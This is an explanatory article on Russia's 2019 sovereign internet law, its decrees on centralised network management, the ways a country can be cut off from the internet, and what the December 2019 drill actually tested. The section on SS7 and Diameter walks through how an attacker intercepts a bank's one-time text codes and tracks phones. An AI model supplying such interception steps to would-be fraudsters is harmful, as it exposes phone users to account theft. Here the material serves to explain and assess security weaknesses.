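# Russia's tests of disconnecting its national internet

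## What disconnecting a country from the internet can mean

Since 2019 Russian law has required regular exercises in running the country's networks without the rest of the internet. The government says the aim is to keep Runet (the networks and services located in Russia and under Russian jurisdiction) working if a hostile power cuts Russia off. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch, in *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), counted at least seven such drills from December 2019 onwards. News outlets widely described the drills of December 2019 and the summer of 2021 as successful disconnections of the whole country. Whether they were depends on what "disconnection" means, because the word covers several different operations.

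### Networks, names and certificates

An operator is a company that carries internet or telephone traffic for customers. Internet traffic travels as packets, small pieces of data each labeled with a numerical destination address. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet along until it arrives.

The internet consists of many thousands of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network or group of networks with its own number and a single routing policy. No operator can reach every address by itself, so each AS uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers elsewhere use it to work out their paths. If an operator withdraws an announcement, the rest of the world soon has no path to those addresses.

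Networks connect to each other over private lines or at exchange points, where many networks pass traffic directly. How hard a country is to cut off depends largely on how many links its networks have to networks abroad, and how many companies own those links. Libya in 2011 had two submarine cables, both ending in Tripoli, and one dominant state network, according to *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013). Russia, by contrast, had more than 5,000 autonomous systems (separately run networks), 41 exchange points and multiple international gateways, according to Phokeer (2024) in *How Isolated is the Russian Internet?*. Phokeer judged complete isolation nearly impossible, based on the network's structure and not on a trial. Phokeer writes for the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns against splitting the internet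 up.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names people use for websites into the numeric addresses routers use. To find example.ru, a phone sends a query to a DNS server, usually one that its network operator runs. If that server has no stored answer, it queries one of the root servers, which replies with the addresses of the servers for .ru. It then queries one of the .ru servers, which replies with the address of the server responsible for example.ru, and that server supplies the site's numeric address.

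Twelve organisations, all based outside Russia, run the root servers. Each runs many copies under shared addresses, including some in Moscow and Krasnoyarsk. Semenyaka (2025) put the total at 1,952 at the end of November 2025. Online maps often mark the organisations' offices, which gives the impression that all the servers are there. According to the root server organisations' *FAQ*, DNS servers store the root's answers for up to two days, and typically fewer than 1% of queries need fresh contact with the root. Russian names would therefore keep working for a while if the country lost access to the foreign root servers, but the copies inside Russia would gradually go out of date without updates from their operators.

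A website certificate is a digital document that confirms that a server belongs to the name in the address bar and lets the browser and the server encrypt their exchange. Each browser carries a list of the certificate issuers it accepts, so it can check a certificate without contacting the issuer. But certificates expire, typically after a few months, and the website then needs a new one.

An ordinary router needs only the address on a packet. Deep packet inspection equipment also examines the contents, so it can recognise a particular website, app or type of connection and then block it, slow it down or redirect it. Russia's version is TSPU, filtering equipment that the state supplies to operators and that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls centrally.

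### Five kinds of disconnection

The crudest method is to cut the cables or switch off the equipment at the border. Dainotti and colleagues point out that someone usually has to be physically present at the equipment, which may be spread over a wide area. In Russia, this would require staff from many companies at many sites. Users would lose foreign services but keep domestic ones that don't depend on anything abroad. Outsiders would notice immediately, because routes over the dead links disappear and test packets get no reply.

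Outside observers recorded a recent example in Afghanistan, where the Taliban's regional shutdown of fibre-optic connections became national on September 29, 2025. Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, used data from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, to show that Afghan traffic fell to zero and the number of announced address blocks dropped from 604 to 197 in twenty minutes. The monitoring project IODA, in *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), recorded a simultaneous drop in routes and in replies to test packets. Engineers withdrawing the routes from a keyboard would have produced much the same readings, so data like these cannot show whether anybody physically unplugged anything.

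Withdrawing BGP routes requires action by every AS with foreign neighbours, or by the few that carry traffic for the others. The work can be done remotely, but all of them must comply. Egypt's government disconnected the country this way on the evening of January 27, 2011, when 51 Egyptian ASes managed more than 3,165 address blocks. One AS kept its 83 blocks online for four more days, and observers speculated that it did so because its customers included the stock exchange and large banks. It then withdrew all 83 almost simultaneously. When the government relented on February 2, more than 2,500 blocks returned in under half an hour.

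When a country's networks withdraw their BGP routes, users see roughly what a cable cut would produce. Some packets may still leave the country, but the replies have no way back. This method is the easiest for outsiders to document because public archives record BGP messages to the second and show which networks took part and in what order.

Governments commonly cut internet access by disrupting routing or by filtering packets, according to an explainer in The Conversation. In packet filtering, equipment discards packets while the BGP announcements stay up. Whoever controls the equipment on the path has to do the filtering, and where control is centralized, a single office can do it. Libya's first outages in 2011 involved route withdrawals, but within weeks it switched to filtering, and on March 3 traffic collapsed while every route stayed in place.

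Iran made the same change over several years. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured the share of the country's allocated address blocks that remained visible in BGP. The share fell from 85% to 55% during the 2019 shutdown, but stayed between 80% and 88% during those of 2022 and 2026. That range is normal for Iran, where some blocks are never on the public internet. Yet in January 2026 the number of Iranian machines that internet-wide scans could find fell by 98%. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from other data. About 98% of the routed address space remained, but only about 3% of test packets got a response.

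Under filtering, a phone can appear connected while nothing loads. An outsider who looks only at BGP may see no change, so an unchanged BGP record during a Russian drill does not rule out filtering. Detecting filtering requires test packets or traffic data, which can also be misleading. After Iran restored access, scans found about 3.6 times as many machines as before the shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the surplus to false replies from a device at the international gateway.

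A country can also switch to a separate naming system without changing any links or routes. The state has to run the system, and operators have to direct their customers' queries to it. Russia has one, the national DNS, which the 2019 law created. If it copies the global system faithfully, users notice nothing. If the state deletes an entry, users see a browser error saying that the site does not exist, with the code DNS_PROBE_FINISHED_NXDOMAIN (Asia-Plus, *Russia removes WhatsApp, Facebook, YouTube, and major news sites from national DNS*, 2026). An outsider can detect the deletion by comparing the national servers' answers with the global ones, but not by using BGP data or test packets.

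Removing sites from the national DNS is a weak form of disconnection when used alone. In February 2026, YouTube and at least 13 other platforms disappeared from it. Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2026) found that YouTube was still reachable through other DNS servers. Complaints on outage-tracking sites rose only modestly. The Insider reported that the deletions affected only customers whose operators use the national DNS.

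Finally, engineers can isolate one network, or a test bench, which is a set of equipment assembled to imitate part of a network. A single operator or laboratory can do this. If the network has live customers, they experience the effects of one of the other methods on a small scale, and outsiders may see one AS drop out of BGP. A bench test affects no customers and gives outsiders nothing to measure, so the public has only the organisers' account. It can show that particular equipment and settings work together, but not that thousands of separately run networks would do the same, or that anyone has a full list of what those networks depend on.

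### A phone in Moscow

Suppose a phone in Moscow opens the website of a shop with a .ru name, whose server is also in Moscow. The shop's product images sit on a foreign delivery network, servers that store copies of large files so that pages load faster. Its certificate also comes from a foreign issuer, as is the norm in Russia. The data company IPinfo found in *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* that Let's Encrypt, an American non-profit, covers about 74% of .ru websites, GlobalSign 13.4% and Google 7.4%.

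On an ordinary day, the phone looks up the shop's name, connects to its server, checks the certificate and receives the text of the page. It then looks up the delivery network's name and fetches the images.

If every cable at the border is cut, a Russian online shop's name still resolves, either from a stored answer or through a root server copy inside Russia. The customer's phone can connect to the shop as long as the path between them does not pass through another country. The browser checks the shop's certificate locally and accepts it, but images hosted abroad do not load. Weeks or months later, the certificate expires and the shop cannot reach the issuer for a new one. Browsers then warn customers away, even though the server still works. A test lasting a few hours would catch the missing images but would almost certainly miss the certificate problem.

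Withdrawing the BGP routes produces the same page and, eventually, the same warning. The only difference is where the image request fails. It may reach the delivery network, but the network's reply then has no route back to Moscow.

The effect of filtering depends on its rules. If the equipment discards all foreign packets, the result is the same as cutting the cables. If it blocks only the delivery network, the images fail to load, but the shop can still renew its certificate. If it allows only services on a state-approved whitelist, the shop itself may become unreachable, even though the phone and the server are in the same city.

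Switching a country to a national DNS can only break name lookups. For example, a shop's web page might load its images from a delivery network abroad. The text loads because the national DNS lists the shop. The images load too, unless the state has deleted the delivery network's name from the national DNS, and even then a customer can get them back by setting the phone to use another DNS server. The shop's certificate remains valid in either case, and the shop can renew it.

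A trial on a test bench doesn't affect a phone loading an online shop's page. Isolating one selected network affects the page only if the phone or the shop is on that network. The page then fails the same way it would for everyone if that method were used across the country.

### Isolation and shutdown

Isolation means cutting traffic between Russian and foreign networks while domestic traffic continues. A shutdown means deliberately denying users some or all internet access, including access to domestic services. Human Rights Watch also uses "shutdown" for the slowing or blocking of individual apps. In the Moscow example, the phone can still load the shop's page during isolation, but it has no internet access during a full shutdown.

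Iran has cut itself off from the global internet both with its domestic network running and with that network shut down. The network it built, the National Information Network, can keep government and other critical services running while the international gateway discards foreign traffic. But in the first phase of the January 2026 shutdown, Aceto and colleagues report, the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines, and SIM cards that are normally exempt from restrictions. Measurements from abroad do not distinguish the two cases well, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka state that they cannot observe the domestic network. Establishing that a country was isolated but still functioning requires evidence collected inside it.

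Isolation is also much harder than a shutdown, because domestic services have to keep working without foreign domain names, files and certificates. Someone has to find and replace those dependencies beforehand. Being able to switch off mobile internet across a region does not show that a government could isolate the country.

Russian law now provides for both isolation and shutdowns. The 2019 law was officially about isolation. In February 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed amendments on shutdowns. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026), they let the Federal Security Service require operators to block internet and telephone connections completely, without a court order, on grounds that the president will define.

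## The 2019 law and the drills it requires

Federal Law 90-FZ, the "sovereign internet law", is the legal basis for both the drills and any real isolation of Runet. The bill reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in December 2018. The Duma passed it on April 16, 2019, President Vladimir Putin signed it on May 1, and most of it took effect on November 1. It amended two existing laws, one on communications and one on information (Markovski and Trepykhalin, *Country Focus Report*, 2021). Markovski and Trepykhalin wrote for ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the global DNS.

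The bill's explanatory memorandum justified it by citing the "aggressive nature" of the US National Cyber Strategy of September 2018, and called for measures to keep the internet in Russia working over the long term. According to Epifanova's *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"* (2020), that strategy accused Russia, China, Iran and North Korea of using cyber tools to undermine the American economy and democracy, and promised to punish cyberattacks. The passages Epifanova quotes do not threaten to disconnect Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans 'Sovereign Internet' Tests to Combat External Threats* (2019) noted that free-speech activists expected the law to tighten government oversight of what Russians do online.

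### The new powers

Epifanova writes that until 2019, Russia controlled its internet mainly by requiring each operator to carry out its rules. China, by contrast, had brought its operators under state control early and sent foreign traffic through a few crossing points. The 2019 law, 90-FZ, gives Roskomnadzor the means to act on Russian networks directly.

Operators must install TSPU, the state's filtering equipment, which Roskomnadzor supplies for free. They have three days to report exactly where they have put it. The government issued its decree on the equipment (Decree 126) in February 2020, three months after the law took effect. The decree lets operators ask the state for an upgrade if the equipment slows their traffic, according to a press report in the legal digest pgplaw.ru (2020).

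The law also sets up a monitoring centre within the state's Radio Frequency Service to watch the networks for threats, and it creates registers. According to an earlier digest, pgplaw.ru (2019), the owner of an exchange point must tell Roskomnadzor where the equipment is, which network addresses it uses and which networks connect there. Networks may exchange traffic only at registered points, and the owners of those points must turn away networks that break the rules. Owners of cross-border links must report what each link is for and what equipment is on it.

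Isolating Russia's internet depends on the registers because officials cannot order the closure of a cross-border link they do not know about. Epifanova counted more than 40 providers on Russia's borders and noted that the authorities did not know about some of the cross-border hubs.

Another provision creates the national DNS. Roskomnadzor writes its rules and decides which groups of domain names it includes, such as .ru, .рф and .su. Major operators had to start using it on January 1, 2021.

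The last of the main powers is centralised management, in which Roskomnadzor gives operators binding orders on routing and traffic during a declared threat.

### How centralised management starts

The government first set out the procedure in Decree 127 of February 12, 2020. It replaced that decree with Decree 1667 of October 27, 2025, *Об утверждении Правил централизованного управления сетью связи общего пользования*, which applies from March 1, 2026 to March 1, 2032.

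Decree 1667 lists 17 kinds of threat under three headings:

- **Stability** covers two: accidents or overloads that leave people without service (including emergency calls), and loss of service at critical facilities.
- **Integrity** covers four, all of them breakdowns in the connections between networks. In one, Russian and foreign networks lose contact and users can no longer reach sites abroad. The decree thus classes isolation itself as a threat for Roskomnadzor to remedy.
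- **Security** covers eleven. Some are what an engineer would expect, such as cyberattacks on network equipment. But seven of the eleven concern banned content, or companies and services that break Russian rules. They include access to information that Russian law restricts, ways around the state's blocks, messaging services that do not identify their users, and hosting companies missing from the state register.

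The digital development ministry, Roskomnadzor and the Federal Security Service (FSB) identify threats using monitoring, research and the results of drills. The ministry and the FSB send their findings to Roskomnadzor, which adds them to a list of threats. Being listed is enough to justify centralised management. The decree does not require a court order or parliamentary vote, and it sets no deadline for removing a threat from the list.

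Under the legal text, Roskomnadzor can also add threats that it has identified alone. This gives it more freedom than Rodeheffer suggests in *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control*, which describes the decision as one for an interagency committee. An expert commission may discuss disputed entries, but Roskomnadzor does not have to convene it. Roskomnadzor then needs the other two bodies to agree to the response plan for each threat.

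If, for example, several foreign carriers stopped exchanging traffic with Russian operators, the FSB could report this to Roskomnadzor as a threat to integrity. Roskomnadzor would list the threat, with a description and an estimate of its effects, and consult the response plan. The plan might require operators to move their foreign traffic to the remaining carriers. Roskomnadzor would then send an order with a deadline to each operator's designated contact, by telephone or through an online account.

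The decree lists a few general measures, including restoring service, changing routes, providing backup lines, reconfiguring equipment and warning users. Some of the Russian press took this as a power to cut the country off. For instance, www1.ru's *Manually* (2025) reported that Roskomnadzor would be able to block external channels and isolate Runet from the rest of the world. The decree names neither step, but its wording is broad enough to allow both. An order to stop exchanging BGP announcements with neighbouring foreign networks, for example, would count as reconfiguring equipment.

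An older Roskomnadzor order, number 224 of July 2019, is more specific about routing. According to Epifanova's summary, it bans operators under centralised management from sending messages through networks outside Russia and requires autonomous systems to connect through exchange points that Roskomnadzor monitors. The ban amounts to isolation if it covers all traffic, but if it covers only traffic between Russian users, it just keeps that traffic inside the country.

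### What operators may refuse

Orders can go to operators, owners of exchange points and cross-border links, and anyone else who holds an AS number. The current rules also cover hosting companies, which do not appear in pgplaw.ru's summary of the 2020 version.

None of them has a right to refuse an order. They must take every necessary measure to comply, and notify Roskomnadzor if they cannot. Roskomnadzor also judges whether an order is technically feasible. It can model the effect on the network, look at data from the TSPU, or phone the operator.

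For threats to security or integrity, Roskomnadzor can control the TSPU directly instead of issuing orders. The operator's only recourse is then to route traffic around the equipment, which Decree 1667 allows in three situations. If the equipment fails and traffic stops, the operator may bypass it as soon as it has posted a notice in its online account. If the equipment performs worse than its design documents specify, or blocks something lawful, the operator must post a notice and wait for Roskomnadzor's instruction. Roskomnadzor has 24 hours to consider the notice.

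An operator can also file a formal complaint about the equipment. A commission chosen by Roskomnadzor has 20 working days to review it. Filing the complaint does not entitle the operator to bypass the equipment in the meantime.

Under the rules, a single regulator can start the process and direct every significant network in the country. It is unclear whether thousands of companies could carry out an unusual order correctly and at the same time. The decree provides for operators who report that they cannot comply, which suggests its drafters expected some failures.

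### Defence or censorship

In August 2020, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, gave a fuller version of the official case than the one in the 2018 memorandum. He said the United States fully controls the DNS. He recalled American discussions about cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, and argued that Russia should prepare for similar decisions affecting the internet.

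The claim about the DNS is weak. Epifanova argues that if someone tampered with the root servers in the United States, operators elsewhere could stop copying from them and keep using the data they had. ICANN's *Mise à jour du rapport de pays* (2022) adds that the root server organisations have committed not to disconnect any country, and that losing a few root servers would at most slow a small share of lookups. ICANN is defending its own system, but stored answers do cover most lookups.

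However, this rebuttal covers only domain names. Foreign carriers, software suppliers or certificate issuers could still stop serving Russia, and IPinfo reports that GlobalSign revoked certificates for Russian websites. Given its foreign relations, the Russian government had some reason to find out what its networks depend on.

Epifanova thinks the law has other aims, namely effective surveillance, state control over the flow of information, and a model of internet governance that other states might copy. She starts with the protests of 2011 to 2013, which the opposition organised largely online. A blacklist of websites came into force in 2012, and the government later extended it to calls for unrest. Parliamentary elections were due in 2021 and a presidential election in 2024. She also notes that specialists can get around deep packet inspection, so the equipment will mostly restrict ordinary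 users. This is a good argument against relying on filtering to stop skilled attackers, but it does not apply to the registers or the rerouting powers, which would be useful in a real cut-off.

Epifanova also objects that the law, which is meant to protect the internet from disconnection, could make it less resilient. If the state steers traffic through registered, monitored points, it creates new choke points, and whoever controls them can shut down much of the network.

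Stadnik's *Sovereign Runet* gives reason to doubt that Russian officials see defence and censorship as separate aims. Official documents rarely use the word "cybersecurity" and instead use "information security", a broader term. Russia's 2016 information security doctrine lists attacks on infrastructure and dependence on foreign hardware alongside unlawful content from abroad and attempts to influence the population's psychology. The doctrine came two years before the American strategy that supposedly prompted the law. Decree 1667 mixes threats in the same way, so the critics are right that censorship is part of the law's purpose, but the fear of a foreign cut-off may still be sincere.

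Members of the Duma made conflicting statements when the revised rules became news in November 2025. Rodeheffer reports that Anton Tkachev, deputy chair of the information policy committee, denied any plan to disconnect Runet, and that its chair, Sergei Boyarsky, said Russia was not following China's path. But another deputy, Aleksei Chepa, said there would be a full disconnection only if there were "interference" in the parliamentary elections of September 2026, and that it would be temporary. Election interference leaves cables and routes intact, so in Chepa's scenario Russia would be disconnecting itself, whereas the bill's sponsors warned in 2018 that other countries might disconnect it.

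### The rules for drills

The law makes the government responsible for exercises and requires operators and other holders of AS numbers to take part. Government Decree 1316 of October 12, 2019 sets the rules and requires a drill at least once a year. It took effect with the law on November 1. Besides operators, the participants are federal agencies, online services that pass messages between users, and the owners of exchange points, cross-border links and private industrial networks.

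The communications ministry drafted the arrangements, and Meduza's *Internet isolation exercises to take place in Russia at least once* (2019) lists the FSB, the defence and emergencies ministries and the state's technical security agency among the bodies that approved them. According to www1.ru's *Роскомнадзор* (2024), the communications ministry and the FSB must also agree to the schedule of drills.

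Decree 1316 sets two broad aims: to keep the internet and the public network in Russia stable, secure and intact, and to practise restoring networks in an emergency. Neither aim requires cutting links to foreign networks. A seminar-room exercise on mobile phone security could satisfy the decree, and so could a trial disconnection. A drill reported as held under the sovereign internet law may therefore have had nothing to do with isolation.

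Under both the 2020 rules and the current ones, a weakness found in a drill can be added to the list of threats, which then gives Roskomnadzor legal grounds for centralised management.

### The 2019 and 2020 schedule

Markovski and Trepykhalin compiled the first five planned drills, with their themes and what had become of each by January 2021.

| Planned date | Theme | Status in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
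| December 23, 2019 | Stability and security of mobile communications; security of the Internet of Things (connected devices such as meters and sensors) | Completed |
| March 20, 2020 | Ways to block internet traffic that uses encrypted DNS | Rescheduled because of COVID-19 |
| June 20, 2020 | Keeping the network stable when parts of it fail, or during natural or man-made disruption | Rescheduled because of COVID-19 |
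| September 20, 2020 | Countering threats that exploit weaknesses in narrowband Internet of Things networks, which link low-power devices | Not held; legislation unfinished |
| December 20, 2020 | Countering attacks that exploit weaknesses in BGP | Pending |

None of the five themes was isolation. The June drill came closest, since a network that can survive losing some of its parts is more likely to survive losing its foreign links. The December 2020 theme was a well-known weakness of BGP. Networks tend to accept each other's announcements without checking them, so an attacker can announce someone else's addresses and divert the traffic. Operators everywhere have reason to defend against this as part of ordinary security work.

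The March theme concerns the censorship side of the law. DNS queries normally travel unencrypted, so an operator can see which site a customer is looking up and block the answer. Two newer protocols, DNS over HTTPS and DNS over TLS, encrypt the query. This makes it harder for Russia to block websites but does not help a foreign power cut Russia off. In September 2020 the ministry published a draft law to ban encryption protocols that hide the names of websites, including these two.

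Drills in the annual programme were cancelled, and ICANN's table records none as completed in 2020. The BGP drill was still "pending" a month after its planned date.

The drill of December 2019 took place on specially designated networks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Internet Is Ready for Isolation, Officials Say After Partial Shutdown* (2019). The government adopted its first rules for centralised management seven weeks later.

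## The December 2019 drill

The main day of the first drill under the 2019 law was December 23, 2019, less than two months after the law took effect. By the next day, some foreign news sites were reporting that Russia had disconnected the whole country from the internet. The communications ministry had announced a much smaller exercise, and the figures reported in the press concern the security of mobile phone networks.

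### Dates, places and participants

On December 19, the ministry told reporters that it would hold the tests in stages on December 23 and that ordinary users would not notice them. Its spokesman, Yevgeny Novikov, called them exploratory. According to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, the participants wanted to identify every outside influence that could affect Russia's internet and communications infrastructure.

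By then, the part of the drill involving energy facilities had already taken place, on December 16 and 17, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which cited the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. UNIAN reported that the drill lasted several days and took place in Moscow, Rostov, Vladimir and other cities. The state news channel Rossiya 24 said it lasted two weeks, according to AFP's *Russia tests 'sovereign' internet amid fears of online isolation* (2019). These accounts are consistent if the early tests ran for a week or two, leading up to the main day on December 23.

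Deputy communications minister Alexei Sokolov led the drill. Meduza's *Russian government begins Internet isolation exercises* (2019) quotes him telling the state news agency RIA Novosti that "today" the participants were working on threats to electrical power, and that transport, industry and other areas would follow. Meduza published this on December 23, almost a week after the dates Vedomosti gave for the energy work. Either that work resumed on the main day or Sokolov used "today" to mean "at this stage". Transport and industry do not appear in the schedule that Markovski and Trepykhalin compiled, which lists other themes for all four drills planned for 2020.

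JAMnews' *Russian internet isolation exercises cause malfunction in airports* takes its list of agencies from the newspaper Novaya Gazeta. The list includes the FSB, the defence, interior and energy ministries, the Federal Guard Service (which protects senior officials), and the Russian Guard, a force of internal troops.

The drill's official theme was the security of mobile communications and the Internet of Things. Sokolov told reporters that participants had also checked whether an intruder could intercept mobile users' traffic and text messages. The energy work may have come under the Internet of Things, since electricity networks use many connected meters and sensors, but the press reports do not explain the link.

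### Whether power facilities went offline

UNIAN reported that Sokolov said energy facilities had been cut off from the worldwide web and had run on Runet alone during those two days of energy work. The ministry, however, said that participants would work through threats "only on selected segments, stands, and training grounds". "Stand" is the usual Russian word for a test bench, and a training ground is a site or closed network set aside for exercises. A segment is a part of a network and may have live users.

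The two statements are compatible, because engineers could have cut the foreign connections of just one section of a power company's network. They would have been working on a selected segment, and Sokolov could still truthfully say that an energy facility had gone without the global internet.

UNIAN's sentence is also weak support for anything larger. It is a translated summary of Vedomosti's report of what Sokolov said, and the words about disconnection are not a direct quotation. The phrase "energy infrastructure objects" could cover a power station, a substation or a single computer system inside one of them. The ministry's assurance doesn't cover the energy work either, because it was about tests still to come and that work was finished by December 19. But every day of the drill took place on the specially designated networks that The Moscow Times described.

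Most likely, the organisers cut the foreign links of a few network segments that belonged to energy facilities or simulated them, while the rest of the power industry stayed connected.

Even so, this was the closest the drill came to isolation. Isolating a facility can reveal whether its software relies on something abroad, such as a manufacturer's maintenance service or a server that checks licences. Two days is too short to expose problems that take longer to appear, such as expired certificates. The test may also have been easy to pass, because engineers commonly keep the systems that control power equipment separate from the public internet. UNIAN reports that Sokolov called the exercises a success, but it does not say how many facilities were involved or what stopped working.

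### How attackers exploit SS7 and Diameter

The figures from the drill concern SS7 and Diameter, the protocols that mobile networks use to send each other signalling messages. These messages keep the phone service running but don't carry the calls or web pages themselves. For example, when a Russian subscriber switches on a phone in Istanbul, the Turkish network sends a signalling message to the Russian one to check that the subscriber is genuine. The Russian network then records where the phone is so that it can send calls and texts there.

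SS7 (Signalling System No. 7) dates from the 1970s and serves 2G and 3G networks. Its designers assumed that only a small group of telephone companies would ever have access, so a network that receives a message generally cannot verify who sent it. Today many companies have access, and criminals or intelligence services can buy it or break into a company that has it.

A thief who knows a Moscow customer's bank password can use SS7 to intercept the one-time code that the bank sends by text. The thief, who has access to SS7 through a small foreign operator, queries the customer's home network and receives the internal number that identifies the customer's SIM card. The thief then sends a message saying that the phone has just joined the foreign operator's network, and the home network updates its record. When the bank sends the code, the home network forwards the text abroad, and the thief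 reads it. The customer notices only that texts have stopped arriving.

Other SS7 messages let an attacker track a phone's owner by finding out which mast the phone is using, or redirect a call through equipment that records it. *Diameter Vulnerabilities* (2018), an industry report, describes intercepting texts and eavesdropping on conversations as quite easy in SS7 networks.

Diameter replaced SS7 for most of these tasks in 4G networks, but operators still largely trust the messages that other operators send them. *Diameter Research* (2017) found flaws that allow eavesdropping, tracking, fraud and theft, despite the billions operators had spent on the upgrade. Many 4G phones also drop back to an older network for some calls, which exposes their owners to SS7 attacks.

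Operators can protect themselves with firewalls that reject implausible messages. For example, if a phone was in Moscow a minute ago, a firewall can discard a message placing it in Brazil. The *SS7 Vulnerabilities and Attack Exposure Report* (2018) had described the weaknesses to operators more than a year before the drill, so the drill tested how well Russian networks coped with a known problem.

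### The results

Mobile networks were poorly protected against the simulated attacks. According to a ministry presentation quoted by Vedomosti, the simulated intruder succeeded in 62.5% of attacks through the SS7 signalling protocol and 50% of attacks through the Diameter protocol.

The Moscow Times, which relayed these percentages, did not give the number of attacks behind them. The SS7 figure, 62.5%, is exactly five eighths, so it could reflect five successes in eight attempts, ten in sixteen or fifteen in twenty-four. If the ministry rounded to one decimal place, any number of attempts below 250 must be a multiple of eight to give 62.5%. The Diameter figure could reflect as few as two attempts, one of them successful.

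The tests may therefore have been very small. If there were eight SS7 attempts, and they were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 86%. But they were probably not a random sample. A tester would more naturally try several different techniques once each, in which case the percentages in the presentation are the shares of techniques that worked. The gap between 62.5% and 50% is no reason to think that Russia's 4G signalling was safer than that of its older networks.

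The percentages also depend on which operators' networks the testers attacked, whether those networks had firewalls, and what access the testers started with. The Moscow Times gives none of these details. It says that over half of the simulated attacks got through "Russia's cyber defenses", which is too broad a description for a test of two telephone protocols.

These results have little bearing on whether Russia's internet could work in isolation. Whether a phone in Moscow can open a Moscow shop's website during a cut-off depends on routes, domain names and the services behind the page. An operator could block every signalling attack and still lose half of the websites its customers use most when the foreign links went down, and failing to block the attacks would not necessarily take domestic websites offline.

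If isolation included cutting the signalling links between Russian and foreign operators, attackers abroad could no longer use those links to reach Russian networks, but Russians would also lose roaming and international texts. An attacker with access to a Russian operator's signalling equipment would be unaffected.

The published results of the December drill include none of the figures that a test of isolation would produce, such as how many operators carried out the order, how long they took, what share of domestic websites still loaded, and how much foreign traffic leaked through.

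### Why officials called it a success

The Daily Star's *Russia tests 'sovereign' internet amid fears of online isolation* quotes Sokolov as saying that the authorities and service providers were, on the whole, "ready to effectively react to emerging risks and threats". This does not contradict the ministry's presentation, because Sokolov was talking about how well people would respond to an attack, while the percentages measure how often an attack got through.

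The drill can reasonably be called a success because it found serious holes in mobile networks. Novikov had described it in advance as exploratory. Companies hire testers to break into their own systems because they would rather learn of a weakness from them than from a criminal, and a test that finds nothing may have been too gentle.

But Sokolov claimed readiness, which needs separate evidence, such as whether operators noticed the simulated intruder, how long they took to react, and whether they blocked the same attack on the second attempt. Neither his remarks nor the quoted part of the presentation includes any of this. His standard was also so loose that almost any result would have met it. The ministry said it would send the results to Putin, who may have received a fuller account.

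### The headlines

Sokolov did not say that Russia had disconnected from anything, but Paganini (2019) wrote in *RuNet*, a post on a security news site, that the government had announced "the complete disconnection of the country from the Internet", and immediately afterwards quoted Sokolov's statement about readiness. OODA Loop, another security site, reported that Russia had successfully disconnected the entire country and rerouted its traffic internally, making Runet the world's largest intranet, or private network. The Argentine news site Notife put the verb in quotation marks in its headline, *Rusia se “desconectó” de Internet global*, but wrote in the text that the government had announced a successful disconnection.

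The story also appears in a guide to international cyber law maintained by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE). Its entry *Russia's sovereign internet (2019 onward)* says that Russia "unplugged" its network in December 2019 to show that it could be isolated successfully.

Other outlets were more careful. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Russia described the tests as exercises to secure its internet infrastructure. NPR's headline, *Russia Claims It Has Successfully Tested An Alternative To The Internet* (2019), used the word "claims", although "an alternative to the internet" suggests a separate network that Russia did not have. The Moscow Times used "partial shutdown" in its headline, then described tests on designated networks that did not affect ordinary users.

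Russian officials are partly to blame for the belief that the drill disconnected the country. The ministry had told reporters beforehand that it would test the reliability of domestic infrastructure if Russia were cut off from the worldwide web. Afterwards, Sokolov spoke of keeping the internet working "in any conditions and under any circumstances". A reader who knew the law's purpose could easily have mistaken a claim that Russia was ready to disconnect for a report that it had done so. But the ministry denied that it was preparing to isolate Runet, and AFP reported the denial on the day of the drill.

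There are good reasons to rule out a national disconnection, even without outside measurements like those made during later drills. December 23 was an ordinary working Monday, and isolation would have cut tens of millions of people off from Google, YouTube and WhatsApp. They would have complained, but Leonid Evdokimov, a Russian security researcher, noted soon afterwards that no user reports supported the story of a disconnection.

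In December 2019, Roskomnadzor lacked the means to disconnect the national internet centrally. Four days before the main day of the drill, Meduza's *A sovereign guardian* (2019) reported that the new rules were still unenforceable in practice and that officials were only testing the filtering hardware, on real users in the Urals. Freedom House likewise dates the first tests of the equipment to late 2019. Reuters' sources said that major operators had begun installing the equipment in Tyumen that September, and one said that the quality of communications had worsened considerably. The rules for centralised management and the duty to use the national DNS came later.

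The government could in principle have pressed the large carriers to withdraw their BGP routes instead, as Egypt's networks did in 2011. But withdrawing routes nationwide would have cut users off immediately. The ministry had promised not to do that, and nobody noticed an outage during the drill.

### Klimarev's criticism

Mikhail Klimarev, director of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian non-profit, called the exercises "just an imitation" in remarks published by JAMnews. He based this on the organisers' failure to announce their plan in advance, which he said the law required. He mockingly pictured incompetent people puffing out their cheeks, discussing things they did not understand, and getting drunk at the end. Klimarev also argued at the time that Russia's roughly 3,500 telecom operators would make a nationwide shutdown technically very difficult.

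The complaint about secrecy is only partly fair. The ministry gave the date and a general description four days ahead, but outsiders could not have worked out from these what the organisers meant to test. Klimarev was guessing when he ridiculed the drill, and the ministry's presentation is evidence against him. Officials who only wanted to put on a show would have had little reason to record that most of the SS7 attacks had worked. They could have invented bad results to justify a bigger budget, but it is simpler to suppose that somebody carried out real attacks on real or realistic equipment.

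Klimarev's claim is better supported if "imitation" means that the drill did not rehearse cutting off a country, since it apparently covered only a few segments and some attacks on phone signalling.

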